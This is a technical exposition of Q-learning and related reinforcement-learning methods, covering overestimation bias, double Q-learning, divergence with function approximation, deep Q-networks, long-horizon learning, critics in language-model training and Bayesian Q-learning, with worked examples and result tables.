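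Q-learning puts this maximum into its targets, so the error passes to earlier states, where another maximum can add to it. If every state has three equally good actions and the noise in their estimates never shrinks, the average overestimate b satisfies b = β(b + 0.85), so b is about 7.6 when β is 0.9. The convergence theorem still holds because suitable step sizes eventually remove the noise, but the bias can persist for a long time.

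An equal overestimate of every action would not affect the agent's choices. Overestimates cause harm when some actions lead to states with more noise or more alternatives than others. In an example from Sutton and Barto, the agent can go right and finish with nothing, or go left to a state with many actions whose payoffs average −0.1 with a variance of 1, so going left is always a mistake. But some of the many estimates there will be above zero by chance, which makes the state look valuable. With ε and α both at 0.1, Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right. Even after long training, it goes left about 10 per cent of the time, while random exploration makes only 5 per cent unavoidable.

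### Double Q-learning

Double Q-learning avoids this bias by using separate data to select an action and to evaluate it. The agent keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and tosses a coin each period to decide which to update. If the coin picks the first table, the agent finds the action a* with the highest value of Q₁ in the successor state and looks up its value in the second table:

Q₁(s,a) ← Q₁(s,a) + α [u + β Q₂(s',a*) − Q₁(s,a)]

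If the coin flip selects the second table, the tables swap roles. The agent can choose its actions using the sum or average of the two tables.

If the errors in the two tables are independent, the second table's estimate averages zero for whichever of the three worthless actions the first table selects. In Sutton and Barto's example, the bias had almost no effect on double Q-learning's results, averaged over 10,000 runs.

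Double Q-learning can also underestimate, however. When the actions have different values, the first table sometimes selects the wrong one, and the second table then correctly gives it a lower value. Suppose the estimate for Cash is exactly 5 and the estimate for Invest varies around 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.03, as it does with a constant step of 0.1. The true value of Start is 5.5. If the noise is roughly normal, the larger of the two estimates is about 5.7 on average, which is 0.2 too high. Double Q-learning selects Cash about 31 per cent of the time, so its estimate of V(Start) averages about 5.34, which is 0.16 too low.

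Double Q-learning needs twice as much memory as ordinary Q-learning but no more computation per step. Each of its two tables receives only half of the updates, which can slow learning. Double Q-learning has been proven to converge, but Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that it was unclear whether it could provably reach a given accuracy with less data than ordinary Q-learning.

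### How much data Q-learning needs

The convergence theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes. Later researchers bounded the number of observations needed to bring the largest error in the table below some level d. They usually begin with a simulator that supplies a fresh successor for every state and action in each round, which removes the problem of exploration. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions in each, and H the effective horizon, 1/(1−β). Li and colleagues collect the known results for utilities between 0 and 1 and errors d below 1:

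| Method | Observations sufficient, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with a step of 1/n | 2ᴴ × SAH⁴/d² |
| Q-learning with a step of 1/n^0.8 | SAH⁵/d^2.5 |
| Q-learning with a step of about 1/(1 + n/H), or a suitable constant | SAH⁴/d² |
| Best possible method | SAH³/d² |

The first two results come from Even-Dar and Mansour (2003). A process with one state, one action and a reward of 1 each period shows why the first has an exponential factor. With β = 0.9, the action's value is 10. If the estimate starts at 0 and the step is 1/n, the nth update reduces the error by a fraction 0.1/n, because the target contains 90% of the old error. It takes about 530 updates to reduce the error from 10 to 5, and each further halving multiplies the total number of updates by about 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With a step of 1/(1 + n/10), the error falls to 5 after 10 updates and to 2.5 after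 30.

Li and colleagues proved the third result, which improved the best previous bound by a factor of H. They also proved that Q-learning with such steps cannot do better in general. It is therefore not minimax optimal, meaning that in the hardest problems it needs more data than the best possible method, about 100 times as much when β = 0.99. When each state has only one action, there is no maximum to take and the rule becomes ordinary temporal-difference learning, which they proved does reach the optimal rate of SH³/d².

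Their hard example shows how the maximum causes the loss. It has four states, one of which offers two identical actions. Each action gives a reward of 1 and usually leads back to the same state, but sometimes leads to a state with no further reward. The two actions have the same value, but the larger of their estimates tends to be too high. The agent then uses this overestimate in its next targets for both actions. Very small step sizes make learning slow and large ones leave too much noise, so no constant step size avoids the problem.

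Model-based methods reach the optimal rate, and so does a variant called variance-reduced Q-learning, in which the agent periodically freezes a copy of its table, uses a large batch of data to estimate the average targets for that copy, and then learns only how the targets have changed since. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concludes that plain Q-learning needs such additions to reach that rate.

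An agent without a simulator sees one transition at a time, and some actions much less often than others. Chen and colleagues explain that bounds for this setting use 1/μ in place of the number of state–action pairs, where μ is the long-run share of periods in which the agent takes its least frequent action. The ε-greedy agent that prefers Cash and Wait takes Sell least often, about once every 840 periods, so 1/μ is about 840, compared with only five state–action pairs.

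Li and colleagues also needed an initial phase whose length depends on the horizon multiplied by the mixing time, the time the process takes to become nearly independent of where it began. The length of Peng's initial phase depends instead on how long the process, run in reverse, takes to get from one state–action pair to another, and this time is not multiplied by the horizon. In a process that almost always alternates between two states, the mixing time grows without limit as the alternation becomes stricter, while Peng's measure stays at four periods. The rest of the bound is still proportional to H⁴, and Peng proves lower bounds that match both parts, apart from logarithmic factors, for certain classes of problems.

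These guarantees cover the worst case and are poor guides to choosing settings in practice. For β = 0.9 and an error of 1, Peng's main theorem requires a constant step below one four-millionth, whereas Sutton and Barto use steps of 0.1 and 0.5 in their examples. Peng also gives a rule for setting the step from data. The agent counts how often it takes each action during the first half of its experience, uses the lowest count to choose a step, and learns from the second half.

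### When the agent's estimates guide its choices

Most of these bounds assume that the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns. If it acts on its changing estimates instead, early errors affect which data it collects and how much utility it gives up. Regret is the total utility lost compared with following the best policy from the start. Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) gave the first regret bounds for Q-learning with its standard update in endless discounted problems, in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*. For softmax choice with a falling temperature, their bound can be almost proportional to the number of periods N when the best actions are close in value. For a mixture of softmax and uniformly random choice that closely resembles the ε-greedy rule, the bound grows roughly as N^(9/10), however close the values are.

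Dividing each bound by N gives an upper limit on the average loss per period. With the second bound, halving this limit takes about 1,000 times as many periods. It takes only four times as many with methods that favour actions with uncertain values, because their bounds grow as √N. The agent may do better than these limits in a particular problem.

*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) lists several variants of Q-learning with such guarantees for problems with episodes of a fixed length L. The best has regret of order L√(SAN), which matches the known lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. Some variants use a step size of (L+1)/(L+n) on the nth visit to give less weight to early targets, which contain the least accurate estimates.

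A proven regret bound does not ensure fast learning in practice. Miskala-Dinç and Prins (2026), in *ReversedQ*, studied a Q-learning variant with such a bound on a task like opening a combination lock, where one wrong action ruins the episode. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best policy 100, the original method scored 9.5. Updating backwards from the end of each episode raised the score to 21.6, and starting from less inflated estimates raised it to 47.4. Using new information sooner and no longer resetting some estimates raised it to 57.4, and all the changes together raised it to 78.8. In a second task, where the agent moves along a chain of 20 states, the combined changes raised the score from 21.8 to 61.8, but the faster updates without resets made no difference on their own.

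## Temporal differences with approximate value functions

The convergence theorem for Q-learning requires a separate table entry for every state and action. No computer could store such a table for backgammon's 10²⁰ states, and a robot may never be in exactly the same state twice. In such problems, the agent calculates action values from a formula with adjustable weights. The formula can be a weighted sum of features, as in Samuel's checkers program, or a neural network with millions of weights. Because all states share the same weights, experience in one state changes the estimates for others, and the agent can estimate the value of a state it has never visited. But an update can also change the estimated value of the next state, which is part of the update's own target.

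Suppose the agent in the running example calculates two of its estimates from a single weight w, using w for Invest and 2w for Sell. With w = 5, this gives 5 and 10, close to the true values of 5.5 and 10. If w is 3, investing and reaching Good gives δ = 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 3.4. With α = 0.1, w rises to 3.34. The estimate for Sell rises too, to 6.68, so the same transition would now give an error of about 3.67. With a table, the error would have fallen to 3.06.

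### The semi-gradient update

With many weights, the agent has to decide how much to change each one. The gradient ∇Q(s,a) lists how fast the estimate changes as each weight increases. For a fixed target y, half the squared error is ½(y − Q(s,a))², and a small step downhill on it is

w ← w + α (y − Q(s,a)) ∇Q(s,a)

Putting the temporal-difference target u + βV(s') in place of y gives

w ← w + α δ ∇Q(s,a)

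In a table, each entry is a weight. The gradient is 1 for the entry of the action just taken and 0 for the rest, so the update is the familiar tabular rule.

The derivation treats the target as a constant, but V(s') also depends on the weights. Including that dependence gives the true downhill step on ½δ²:

w ← w + α δ [∇Q(s,a) − β ∇V(s')]

Sutton and Barto call the shorter rule a semi-gradient method because it leaves out the second term. Monte Carlo learning has no such term because its target, the return, does not depend on the weights. Its updates are therefore true gradient descent on the squared error, and they converge to a local optimum if the step sizes shrink suitably.

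Even in a table, the semi-gradient rule is not gradient descent on any fixed function. In the running example, raising the estimate for Sell by 1 raises the average target for Invest by 0.45, but raising the estimate for Invest has no effect on the target for Sell. If both updates were slopes of a single smooth function, each estimate would affect the other's update equally. Tabular methods converge because discounting produces a contraction, which a shared formula can undo.

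### Minimising the squared error

An agent that uses the longer rule does not diverge, because it reduces a fixed quantity, the average squared temporal-difference error. But if transitions are random, it settles on the wrong values, even when it stores each value separately in a table.

In the running example, even the true values have an average δ² of 20.25 for Invest. An agent that always invests, and sells when it can, gets a lower total squared error per episode, on average, by valuing Good at about 7.8 and Bad at about 2.2. These estimates create errors of about 2.2 at the last step, which add 5.0 to the average total. But they also narrow the gap between the two successors from 10 to 5.5, which cuts the squared error for Invest to 6.2, so the total is 11.2 instead of 20.25. The estimate for Invest is still 5.5, but the estimate for Good is now too low, though Good leads to a guaranteed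 payment of 10, and the estimate for Bad is positive, though Bad is worthless. Sutton and Barto show the same effect in a similar process, where true values of 1 and 0 become 3/4 and 1/4.

It is better to minimise the square of the average error, called the squared Bellman residual, which is zero for the true values. To estimate it without bias, the agent needs two independent successors of the same state and action. With the true values, each successor gives an error of 4.5 or −4.5. The product of two independent errors is 20.25 half the time and −20.25 the other half, so it averages zero. With a single successor, the agent can only square the one error, which always gives 20.25.

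This is the double-sampling problem. An agent with a simulator can return to the earlier state and sample another successor, but an agent acting in the world sees only one and, in a large problem, seldom returns to the same state. If transitions are deterministic, one sample is enough because a second would be identical.

Sutton and Barto argue against minimising the Bellman residual even when two samples are available. Suppose Start is really two equally common states that the formula cannot distinguish, and investing always leads to Good from one and to Bad from the other. Every transition is now deterministic, but the shared estimate for Invest must be too low for one state and too high for the other. The values with the smallest squared residual are again 7.8 for Good and 2.2 for Bad. When chance decided the outcome, the minimum was at 10 and 0, yet the agent's data look exactly the same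 in both cases. The agent therefore cannot learn which values minimise the residual, however much data it has. The semi-gradient rule finds 10 and 0 in both cases, and Sutton and Barto add that it is usually much faster.

### How estimates diverge

The drawback of the semi-gradient rule is that the estimates may never converge. In Sutton and Barto's simplest example, a state with estimated value w leads to a state with estimated value 2w. No utility is ever received, so both true values are zero and w = 0 is exactly right.

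Suppose w starts at 10 and β is 0.9. The transition gives δ = 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and with α = 0.1, w rises to 10.8. The next visit gives δ = 8.64 and raises w to 11.66. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2β − 1), which is 1.08 here, so w grows without limit. This growth happens whenever β is above 1/2, and a smaller α only slows it.

The agent in this example never updates the second state. Suppose it also learns from the transition out of that state, which ends the process with no utility. This second transition has an error of −2w and a gradient of 2. After the first update raises w to 10.8, the second lowers it by 0.1 × 2 × 21.6 = 4.32, to 6.48. Repeating the two updates shrinks w toward zero.

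Off-policy data can leave out the transition that would correct an estimate. Suppose the agent in the running example always waits in Good. It never updates its estimate for Sell directly, but Q-learning still uses that estimate in the target for Invest. Once Sell has the higher estimate in Good, the average error for Invest is 1 + 0.45 × 2w − w = 1 − 0.1w, so w settles at 10. The estimates are then 10 for Invest and 20 for Sell, both far too high. In a boom, when Good follows with probability 0.8, the average error is 1 + 0.44w, which is positive for every positive w, so the estimates diverge.

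Baird constructed a fuller example in 1995, with seven states, two actions and no utility. One action leads to the seventh state and the other to one of the first six at random. The agent takes the second action six times out of seven while learning the values of always taking the first. The formula has eight weights for seven states and can represent the true values exactly. With β = 0.99, the weights still diverge for any positive step size. They diverge even if the agent uses the exact average over successors instead of a sample and updates every state at once, so random noise is not the cause. The weights converge if the agent updates the states as often as the policy under evaluation would visit them.

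These examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. A method that gives up any one of the three can avoid instability. A table keeps the estimates separate, complete returns do not depend on the weights, and on-policy data include the transitions that correct an inflated estimate of the next state's value. Combining all three makes divergence possible but not certain. In 2018 Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent followed an ε-greedy policy, although nobody had proved that it could not.

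### When convergence is guaranteed

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that semi-gradient learning converges when the estimates are weighted sums of fixed features and the data come from the policy whose values the agent is learning. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink suitably and features that satisfy some technical conditions. The weights approach the temporal-difference fixed point, where the average update is zero.

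On-policy data matter because of how often the agent visits each state. Let z(s) be the gap between the current estimate for state s and the estimate at the fixed point. An update at s corrects z(s), but the gap at the successor shifts its target by βz(s'). On average, the updates shrink the gaps if

β E[z(s) z(s')] < E[z(s)²]

In the long run, an agent that follows one policy arrives in each state as often as it leaves it, so z(s') has the same average square as z(s). The average product of two such quantities cannot exceed their average square, so the inequality holds because β is below 1. It fails in the two-state example, where the agent updates only the first state. There z(s) is w and z(s') is 2w, so the left side is 1.8w² and the right side is w².

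The estimates at the fixed point are generally less accurate than the best the formula can produce. Sutton and Barto show that, for a process that never ends, the mean squared error is at most 1/(1−β) times the lowest possible, which is 10 times for β = 0.9 and 100 times for β = 0.99. The error is often much closer to the minimum. If the agent in the running example always invests and sells, w settles at about 5.24, while the most accurate w is 5.17. The squared error is then only 9 per cent above the minimum. Monte Carlo learning would reach the minimum, but with noisier targets.

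The theorem does not cover Q-learning, which uses off-policy data, or neural networks, whose features change during training. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a nonlinear formula whose estimates diverge even with on-policy data.

### Deep Q-networks

Despite the lack of a guarantee, researchers began to get good results from Q-learning with neural networks in 2013, when Mnih and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network (DQN). It learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. The agent stored its transitions in a replay buffer and trained on random samples from it. Consecutive frames are very similar, so random sampling gave the network more varied examples. The buffer also let the agent use each transition many times.

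The 2015 version of DQN added a target network, a copy of the network with frozen weights. The agent uses the copy to calculate its targets and periodically updates it with the current weights. Between updates the targets stay fixed, so training is ordinary regression.

A target network can slow divergence without preventing it. In the two-state example, a copy frozen at w = 10 gives the first state a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18. The agent moves w towards 18, and if w gets there before the copy is refreshed, the next target is 0.9 × 36 = 32.4. The copy also delays learning, because new information reaches the targets only at the next refresh. A replay buffer makes the data more off-policy, since it holds transitions from the agent's older policies.

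*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) showed that Q-learning can do without both. Its method, PQN, runs many copies of the environment in parallel and learns from the latest transitions. For stability, it relies mainly on layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a network layer to a standard mean and spread. In the two-state example, the estimates diverge because the successor's feature is twice as large as the first state's. Normalisation limits the size of the features in every state, so it limits the successor's effect on the update. A mild penalty on large weights removes the remaining instability.

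Gallici and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network of this kind converges even with off-policy data, given suitable step sizes. The theorem does not ensure that the resulting values are accurate, and a heavy penalty would pull them towards zero. In Baird's example, combining normalisation with the penalty stopped the divergence, and normalisation accounted for most of the effect.

On the 57 Atari games, PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, an elaborate descendant of DQN, in about a fiftieth of the training time, though it needed somewhat more frames of play. It reached human level in 40 of the games and did worst in those that require a lot of exploration. Adding a buffer of a million transitions did not improve the final score and made training about six times slower. PQN also did much better with targets that mixed several lengths (λ = 0.65) than with one-step targets, so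 its success was only partly due to avoiding divergence.

Another recent change replaces squared error with a classification loss. The network divides the range of possible values into intervals and assigns a probability to each, and its estimate is the probability-weighted average. In a common version called HL-Gauss, training spreads each target over neighbouring intervals following a normal curve. With the true successor values, the targets for Invest are 10 after Good and 1 after Bad. The network would learn to put half the probability near 10 and half near 1, for an average of 5.5.

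*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) argues that classification losses help value functions scale. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-class version in its method. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses HL-Gauss for all the methods in one comparison. Their success rates still ranged from 0.46 to 0.82, depending on how each method built its targets, so the loss does not remove the difficulty of learning over long horizons.

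### Learning over long horizons

Park and colleagues tested whether more data and larger networks were enough to solve long tasks in offline learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. The four simulated tasks were moving eight cubes with a robot arm, solving two versions of a button puzzle and steering a humanoid through a large maze. The datasets contained up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual size. To isolate the problem of long horizons, they gave the agents the exact state instead of camera images and removed goals that the recorded behaviour did not cover.

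None of the four standard methods tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success rates often stopped improving long before the data ran out. Enlarging the network 35-fold, to 591 million weights, helped on some tasks but did not solve any of the hardest ones. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, so the recorded behaviour was probably not the problem.

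To find the cause, Park and colleagues used a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states. One action in each state moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared one-step Q-learning with a version using 64-step targets. Both methods had data covering every state and action. The temporal-difference errors were similar, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and different learning rates made little difference.

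Temporal-difference errors add up to the error against the final outcome, so many small errors can hide a large one, as Xu and colleagues explain. Suppose a deterministic chain without discounting has 4,096 steps, each with a Bellman residual of about 0.1 in size. The error in the first value is about 0.1 × √4096 = 6.4 if the residuals are unrelated and partly cancel, but about 410 if they all have the same sign. The training loss, which averages the squared residuals, is about 0.01 in both cases. Discounting limits the accumulation to roughly the effective horizon.

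Longer targets reduce the number of estimates in the chain, and Park and colleagues found that they substantially improved results on many of the tasks. Only versions of SHARSA, their own method, had some success on all four tasks. SHARSA also divides the task by choosing an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. But no method mastered all four tasks with a billion transitions. The researchers acknowledge that one-step learning might succeed with a far larger network and a very low learning rate, but they consider this impractical.

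A longer target also includes more of the recorded actions, which may be poor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that it then becomes unclear which policy the estimates describe.

Xu and colleagues therefore choose the length of each target separately. Their method, HQL, trains a model to imitate the recorded behaviour and uses it to propose several alternative actions. A target continues through a recorded action only if that action's current estimated value is at least as high as that of every alternative. In a record of investing and then waiting, the target for Invest would stop at Good if Sell were an alternative with a higher estimate than Wait.

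On six groups of simulated robot tasks, HQL's average success rate was 0.40 after a million training steps on recorded data and 0.74 after another million with new experience. The best method with fixed-length targets reached 0.49 after the same training. On eight longer manipulation tasks, a version of HQL that chooses 25 actions at a time reached 0.82, compared with 0.53 for 100-step targets and 0.46 for 200-step targets, though each method had only one training run. In the first set of tasks, 77 per cent of HQL's targets were one step long and none exceeded six, so the gain came mostly from choosing which targets to extend. HQL makes this choice using its own estimates, so a wrong ranking can stop a good target or extend a bad one.

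When the task is to reach a goal, an agent can also combine the value of getting from the present state to a halfway point with the value of getting from there to the goal. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *GTRL* that this can reduce the number of successive updates from about T to about log T for a goal T steps away. However, the method treats every recorded transition as one the agent can repeat at will. In the running example, it would assume that investing always leads to Good, and more data would not correct this mistake. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore add a one-step temporal-difference target, which averages over lucky and unlucky next states, and keep the halfway points for covering long distances. Their combined method had the highest average success rate on 19 tasks.

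One-step Q-learning has not scaled well to long horizons in these experiments. The methods that do better still use temporal differences, but they shorten the chain of estimates or correct only the steps where chance matters.

### Value functions in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. Each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the text so far. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for example when a checker finds that an answer is correct.

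Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor–critic method in which a second network, the critic, estimates the state value V(s) after each token. To calculate a token's advantage, PPO sums the temporal-difference errors that follow it, with weights that fall by a factor of βλ per step, as in TD(λ). The critic therefore lets PPO credit individual steps in a long answer.

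Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers are correct, every token in those two has an advantage of 1 and every token in the others has an advantage of −1. GRPO does not bootstrap, and it gives decisive and irrelevant steps in the same answer the same advantage.

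*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) says that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 showed strong reasoning with GRPO, because they wanted to save memory and simplify their code, and because they distrusted the critics' estimates. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that those estimates are badly biased when tasks are long and rewards are rare, but these are also the tasks where GRPO's lack of step-by-step credit matters most.

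Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied how heavily PPO relied on its critic and the batch size, which is the number of complete attempts per update. The columns below show the approximate weight that PPO gave to the actual outcome at the start of a long task. A lower weight means more bootstrapping.

| Task | Nearly 0 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
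|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| Simulated running robot, 200 steps | PPO's lead gone from 256 | PPO ahead at 65,536 | PPO ahead at 65,536 |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | PPO's lead gone from 1,024 | PPO's lead gone from 256 |
| Computer terminal tasks | Not tested | PPO's lead gone from 2,048 | PPO's lead gone from 2,048 |

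PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches because the critic reduces noise. Averaging over a larger batch also reduces noise, so the critic helps less, but no batch size removes the bias from its mistaken estimates. Where the two methods performed equally well, GRPO needed less computation. The language-model results call for some caution because the terminal comparison used one training run per setting and the critic in the mathematics runs saw the correct answer. The critics also learned from complete returns, so only the advantage calculations used bootstrapping.

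Large batches require a lot of computing when each attempt takes hours. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, some of which took more than 300 commands. A batch of attempts used hundreds of hours of computing in isolated test environments. They ran each task once per update, which left no group of attempts to average over, and kept a critic as large as the model. Training with PPO raised the share of tasks solved on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. They also gave partial credit based on how many checks each attempt passed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the critic.

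A critic is useful for assigning credit only if its estimates change when an answer becomes more or less likely to succeed. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics can distinguish one answer from another but fail to track changes in value within an answer. If V(s) stays the same from token to token and there is no discounting, every temporal-difference error before the last is zero. With λ = 1, all the tokens then receive the same advantage, as they do in GRPO.

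## Bayesian Q-learning: probability distributions over action values

Most of the methods so far reduce an action to a single number. The agent can use that number to pick the action that looks best, but not to decide which other actions are worth trying. Suppose the agent in the running example has invested three times, selling whenever it could, and its returns were 10, 1 and 1. Their average is 4, so Invest ranks below Cash. If the same average came from 3,000 investments, the agent could safely give up investing, but after only three, the low average may just be bad luck. The table contains a 4 in both cases, so an ε-greedy agent tries Invest equally often.

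The two cases differ in value uncertainty, the agent's doubt about the expected return. The returns have a standard deviation of 4.5 however often the agent invests, but the standard error of their average falls from about 2.6 after three investments to about 0.08 after 3,000. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the distinction with a fair coin. As the tosses accumulate, beliefs about the probability of heads narrow around 1/2, while the distribution of outcomes stays split between heads and tails. A value network trained with a classification loss learns the distribution of outcomes, but the agent needs the distribution of beliefs to decide what to try.

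### Beliefs about returns

Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998), in *Bayesian Q-learning*, replaced each entry in the Q-learning table with a probability distribution. They made four assumptions:

- The return from taking an action and then following the best policy has a normal distribution, with unknown mean and variance. The mean is Q*(s,a).
- Before the agent has any data, its beliefs about different state–action pairs are independent.
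- Each of these initial beliefs has a particular form, called normal-gamma.
- The beliefs remain independent and normal-gamma as data arrive.

The first assumption is reasonable if β is close to 1 and the process keeps moving among its states, because the return is then a sum of many random utilities. It describes Invest poorly, because that action's return is always 10 or 1. Dearden and colleagues consider the second assumption fairly harmless, but they acknowledge that data will probably violate the independence assumed in the fourth, because the Bellman equations make the values depend on one another. If the agent raises its estimate for Sell from 7 to 10, it should also raise its estimate for Invest by 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. With independent beliefs, it does not do so until it invests again. Methods based on Gaussian processes or Kalman filters track such correlations.

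A normal-gamma belief uses four numbers, m, n, g and h. The precision ρ of the return (1 divided by its variance) has a gamma distribution with shape g and rate h. Given ρ, the belief about Q(s,a) is normal with mean m and variance 1/(nρ). So m is the agent's estimate of Q(s,a), and n acts as the number of returns behind that estimate. The agent expects returns to have a variance of h/(g−1), and its belief about their mean, Q(s,a), has a variance of h/(n(g−1)).

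If the agent could observe k complete returns, with average M₁ and average square M₂, Bayes' rule would give

m ← (nm + kM₁)/(n + k)

h ← h + k(M₂ − M₁²)/2 + nk(M₁ − m)²/(2(n + k))

with n rising by k and g by k/2. (The right-hand sides use the old values.) Suppose the agent starts with m = 5, n = 1, g = 2 and h = 20, so its belief about Invest has a standard deviation of about 4.5. After returns of 10, 1 and 1, its estimate is 4.25 and the standard deviation is about 2.2. A value above 5 is still quite plausible.

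After a single return, m moves 1/(n+1) of the way towards it. This is the usual rule for a plain average, but the agent now also tracks how much data the average is based on.

### Learning about a total from one period

However, the agent's beliefs concern complete returns, and it updates them after seeing only one period's utility and the next state. If it invests and reaches Good, it knows the return will be 1 + 0.9R', where R' is the return from Good, but it does not know R'. Its belief about R' is its belief about the return from the action that currently looks best in Good. Dearden and colleagues propose two ways to use this belief.

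In moment updating, the agent imagines drawing a very large number of values of R' from its belief and treats the resulting totals as data with a combined weight of one observation. Only the first two moments of these totals matter:

M₁ = u + β E[R']

M₂ = u² + 2βu E[R'] + β² E[R'²]

The agent puts these into the update above with k = 1. The calculation is quick, but it makes the agent overconfident. Uncertainty about R' raises M₂, which raises the agent's estimate of how much returns from Invest vary. But n still rises by a full unit, as if the agent had observed a real return.

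For example, suppose that investing always leads to Good, but every trial is interrupted there, so the agent never learns what selling pays. It believes that returns from selling have a standard deviation of 4 around an unknown mean, and its belief about that mean has a standard deviation of 3. Since it knows everything else about investing, its uncertainty about the value of Invest should stay at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 however often it invests. With moment updating, this uncertainty instead falls to about 0.45 after 100 investments and continues towards zero.

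In mixture updating, the agent works out what it would believe about Invest for each possible value of R' and averages these beliefs, weighting each by the probability of that value. A higher R' would give a higher estimate for Invest, so uncertainty about Good widens the agent's belief about Invest's mean return. In the example, if the agent knows how much returns vary, repeated mixture updates settle at a standard deviation of exactly 2.7.

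The method is less reliable when transitions are random. If investing leads to Good only half the time, the uncertainty about Invest should stay at 1.35 once the agent knows the odds. Mixture updating can still shrink it towards zero, though more slowly than moment updating does. This happens because mixture updating treats the uncertainty about Good as independent on each visit, although the same uncertainty carries over from one visit to the next.

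Mixture updating also takes more computation. The average of many normal-gamma beliefs is not normal-gamma, so after each step the agent replaces it with the closest normal-gamma belief, which requires numerical integration.

### Choosing what to try

Dearden and colleagues compare two ways of using the agent's beliefs to choose actions. In Q-value sampling, the agent draws one value for each action from its current beliefs and takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being best. Thompson proposed this idea in 1933, and it is often called Thompson sampling or posterior sampling.

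The other method estimates how much the agent would gain by learning an action's true value, x. If the action is not the current best action, the information helps only when x exceeds the best action's mean, and the gain is the difference. If it is the current best action, the information helps only when x is below the second-best action's mean. The average gain is called the value of perfect information, or VPI. The agent takes the action with the largest sum of mean and VPI.

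Suppose the agent knows that Cash is worth 5 and has a normal belief about Invest:

| Mean for Invest | Standard deviation | Chance that Invest beats Cash | VPI of Invest | Mean plus VPI | Choice by VPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.11 | 5.01 | Invest |
| 4 | 4 | 40% | 1.15 | 5.15 | Invest |
| 3 | 4 | 31% | 0.79 | 3.79 | Cash |

Q-value sampling invests 40 per cent of the time in both of the first two cases, although the agent has ten times as much to gain from information in the second. VPI reflects this difference. In the second case, investing has an expected value 1 lower than taking the cash, but the information is worth 1.15.

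In the third case, the VPI agent always takes the cash, so its belief about Invest never changes. An agent that uses Q-value sampling would invest 31 per cent of the time. The VPI rule is myopic because it counts the benefit of information for only one choice. An agent that will face the same choice many times could reasonably give up 2 once for an expected gain of up to 0.79 on every later visit. On the other hand, VPI assumes that one trial reveals the action's exact value, when a trial supplies only one more observation.

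Because of this difference, Dearden and colleagues could prove convergence only for moment updating, though they conjectured that the means also converge under mixture updating. With moment updating, the estimates converge to Q* and the uncertainty vanishes if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Q-value sampling ensures that the agent does this, but VPI does not unless the agent adds some random exploration.

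### Results on three small tasks

Dearden and colleagues tested their methods on three tasks. In Chain, the agent can move along five states to reach a reward of 10 or return to the beginning for a reward of 2, and 20 per cent of the time it does the opposite of what it chose. In Loop, two loops of five steps start from the same state, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 2. In Maze, which has 264 states, the agent should collect three flags before going to the goal.

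*A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning* (Strens, 2000) tests a model-based method on the same tasks. The agent draws a complete set of transition probabilities and utilities from its beliefs, solves the Bellman equation for them, and follows the resulting policy for a whole trial. The table gives the average total utility in the second phase of learning, which lasted 1,000 steps in Chain and Loop and 20,000 in Maze.

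| Method | Chain | Loop | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with random exploration (Dearden and colleagues) | 1,611 | 198 | 161 |
| Q-learning with random exploration (Strens) | 1,597 | 392 | 1,135 |
| Q-learning with softmax choice | 1,623 | 200 | 1,024 |
| IEQL+ | 2,557 | 293 | 253 |
| Q-value sampling, moment updating | 1,894 | 263 | 176 |
| Q-value sampling, mixture updating | 1,307 | 237 | 122 |
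| VPI, moment updating | 2,234 | 340 | 660 |
| VPI, mixture updating | 2,417 | 340 | 1,100 |
| Model-based sampling (Strens) | 3,611 | 398 | 1,763 |
| Best possible | 3,677 | 400 | about 1,880 |

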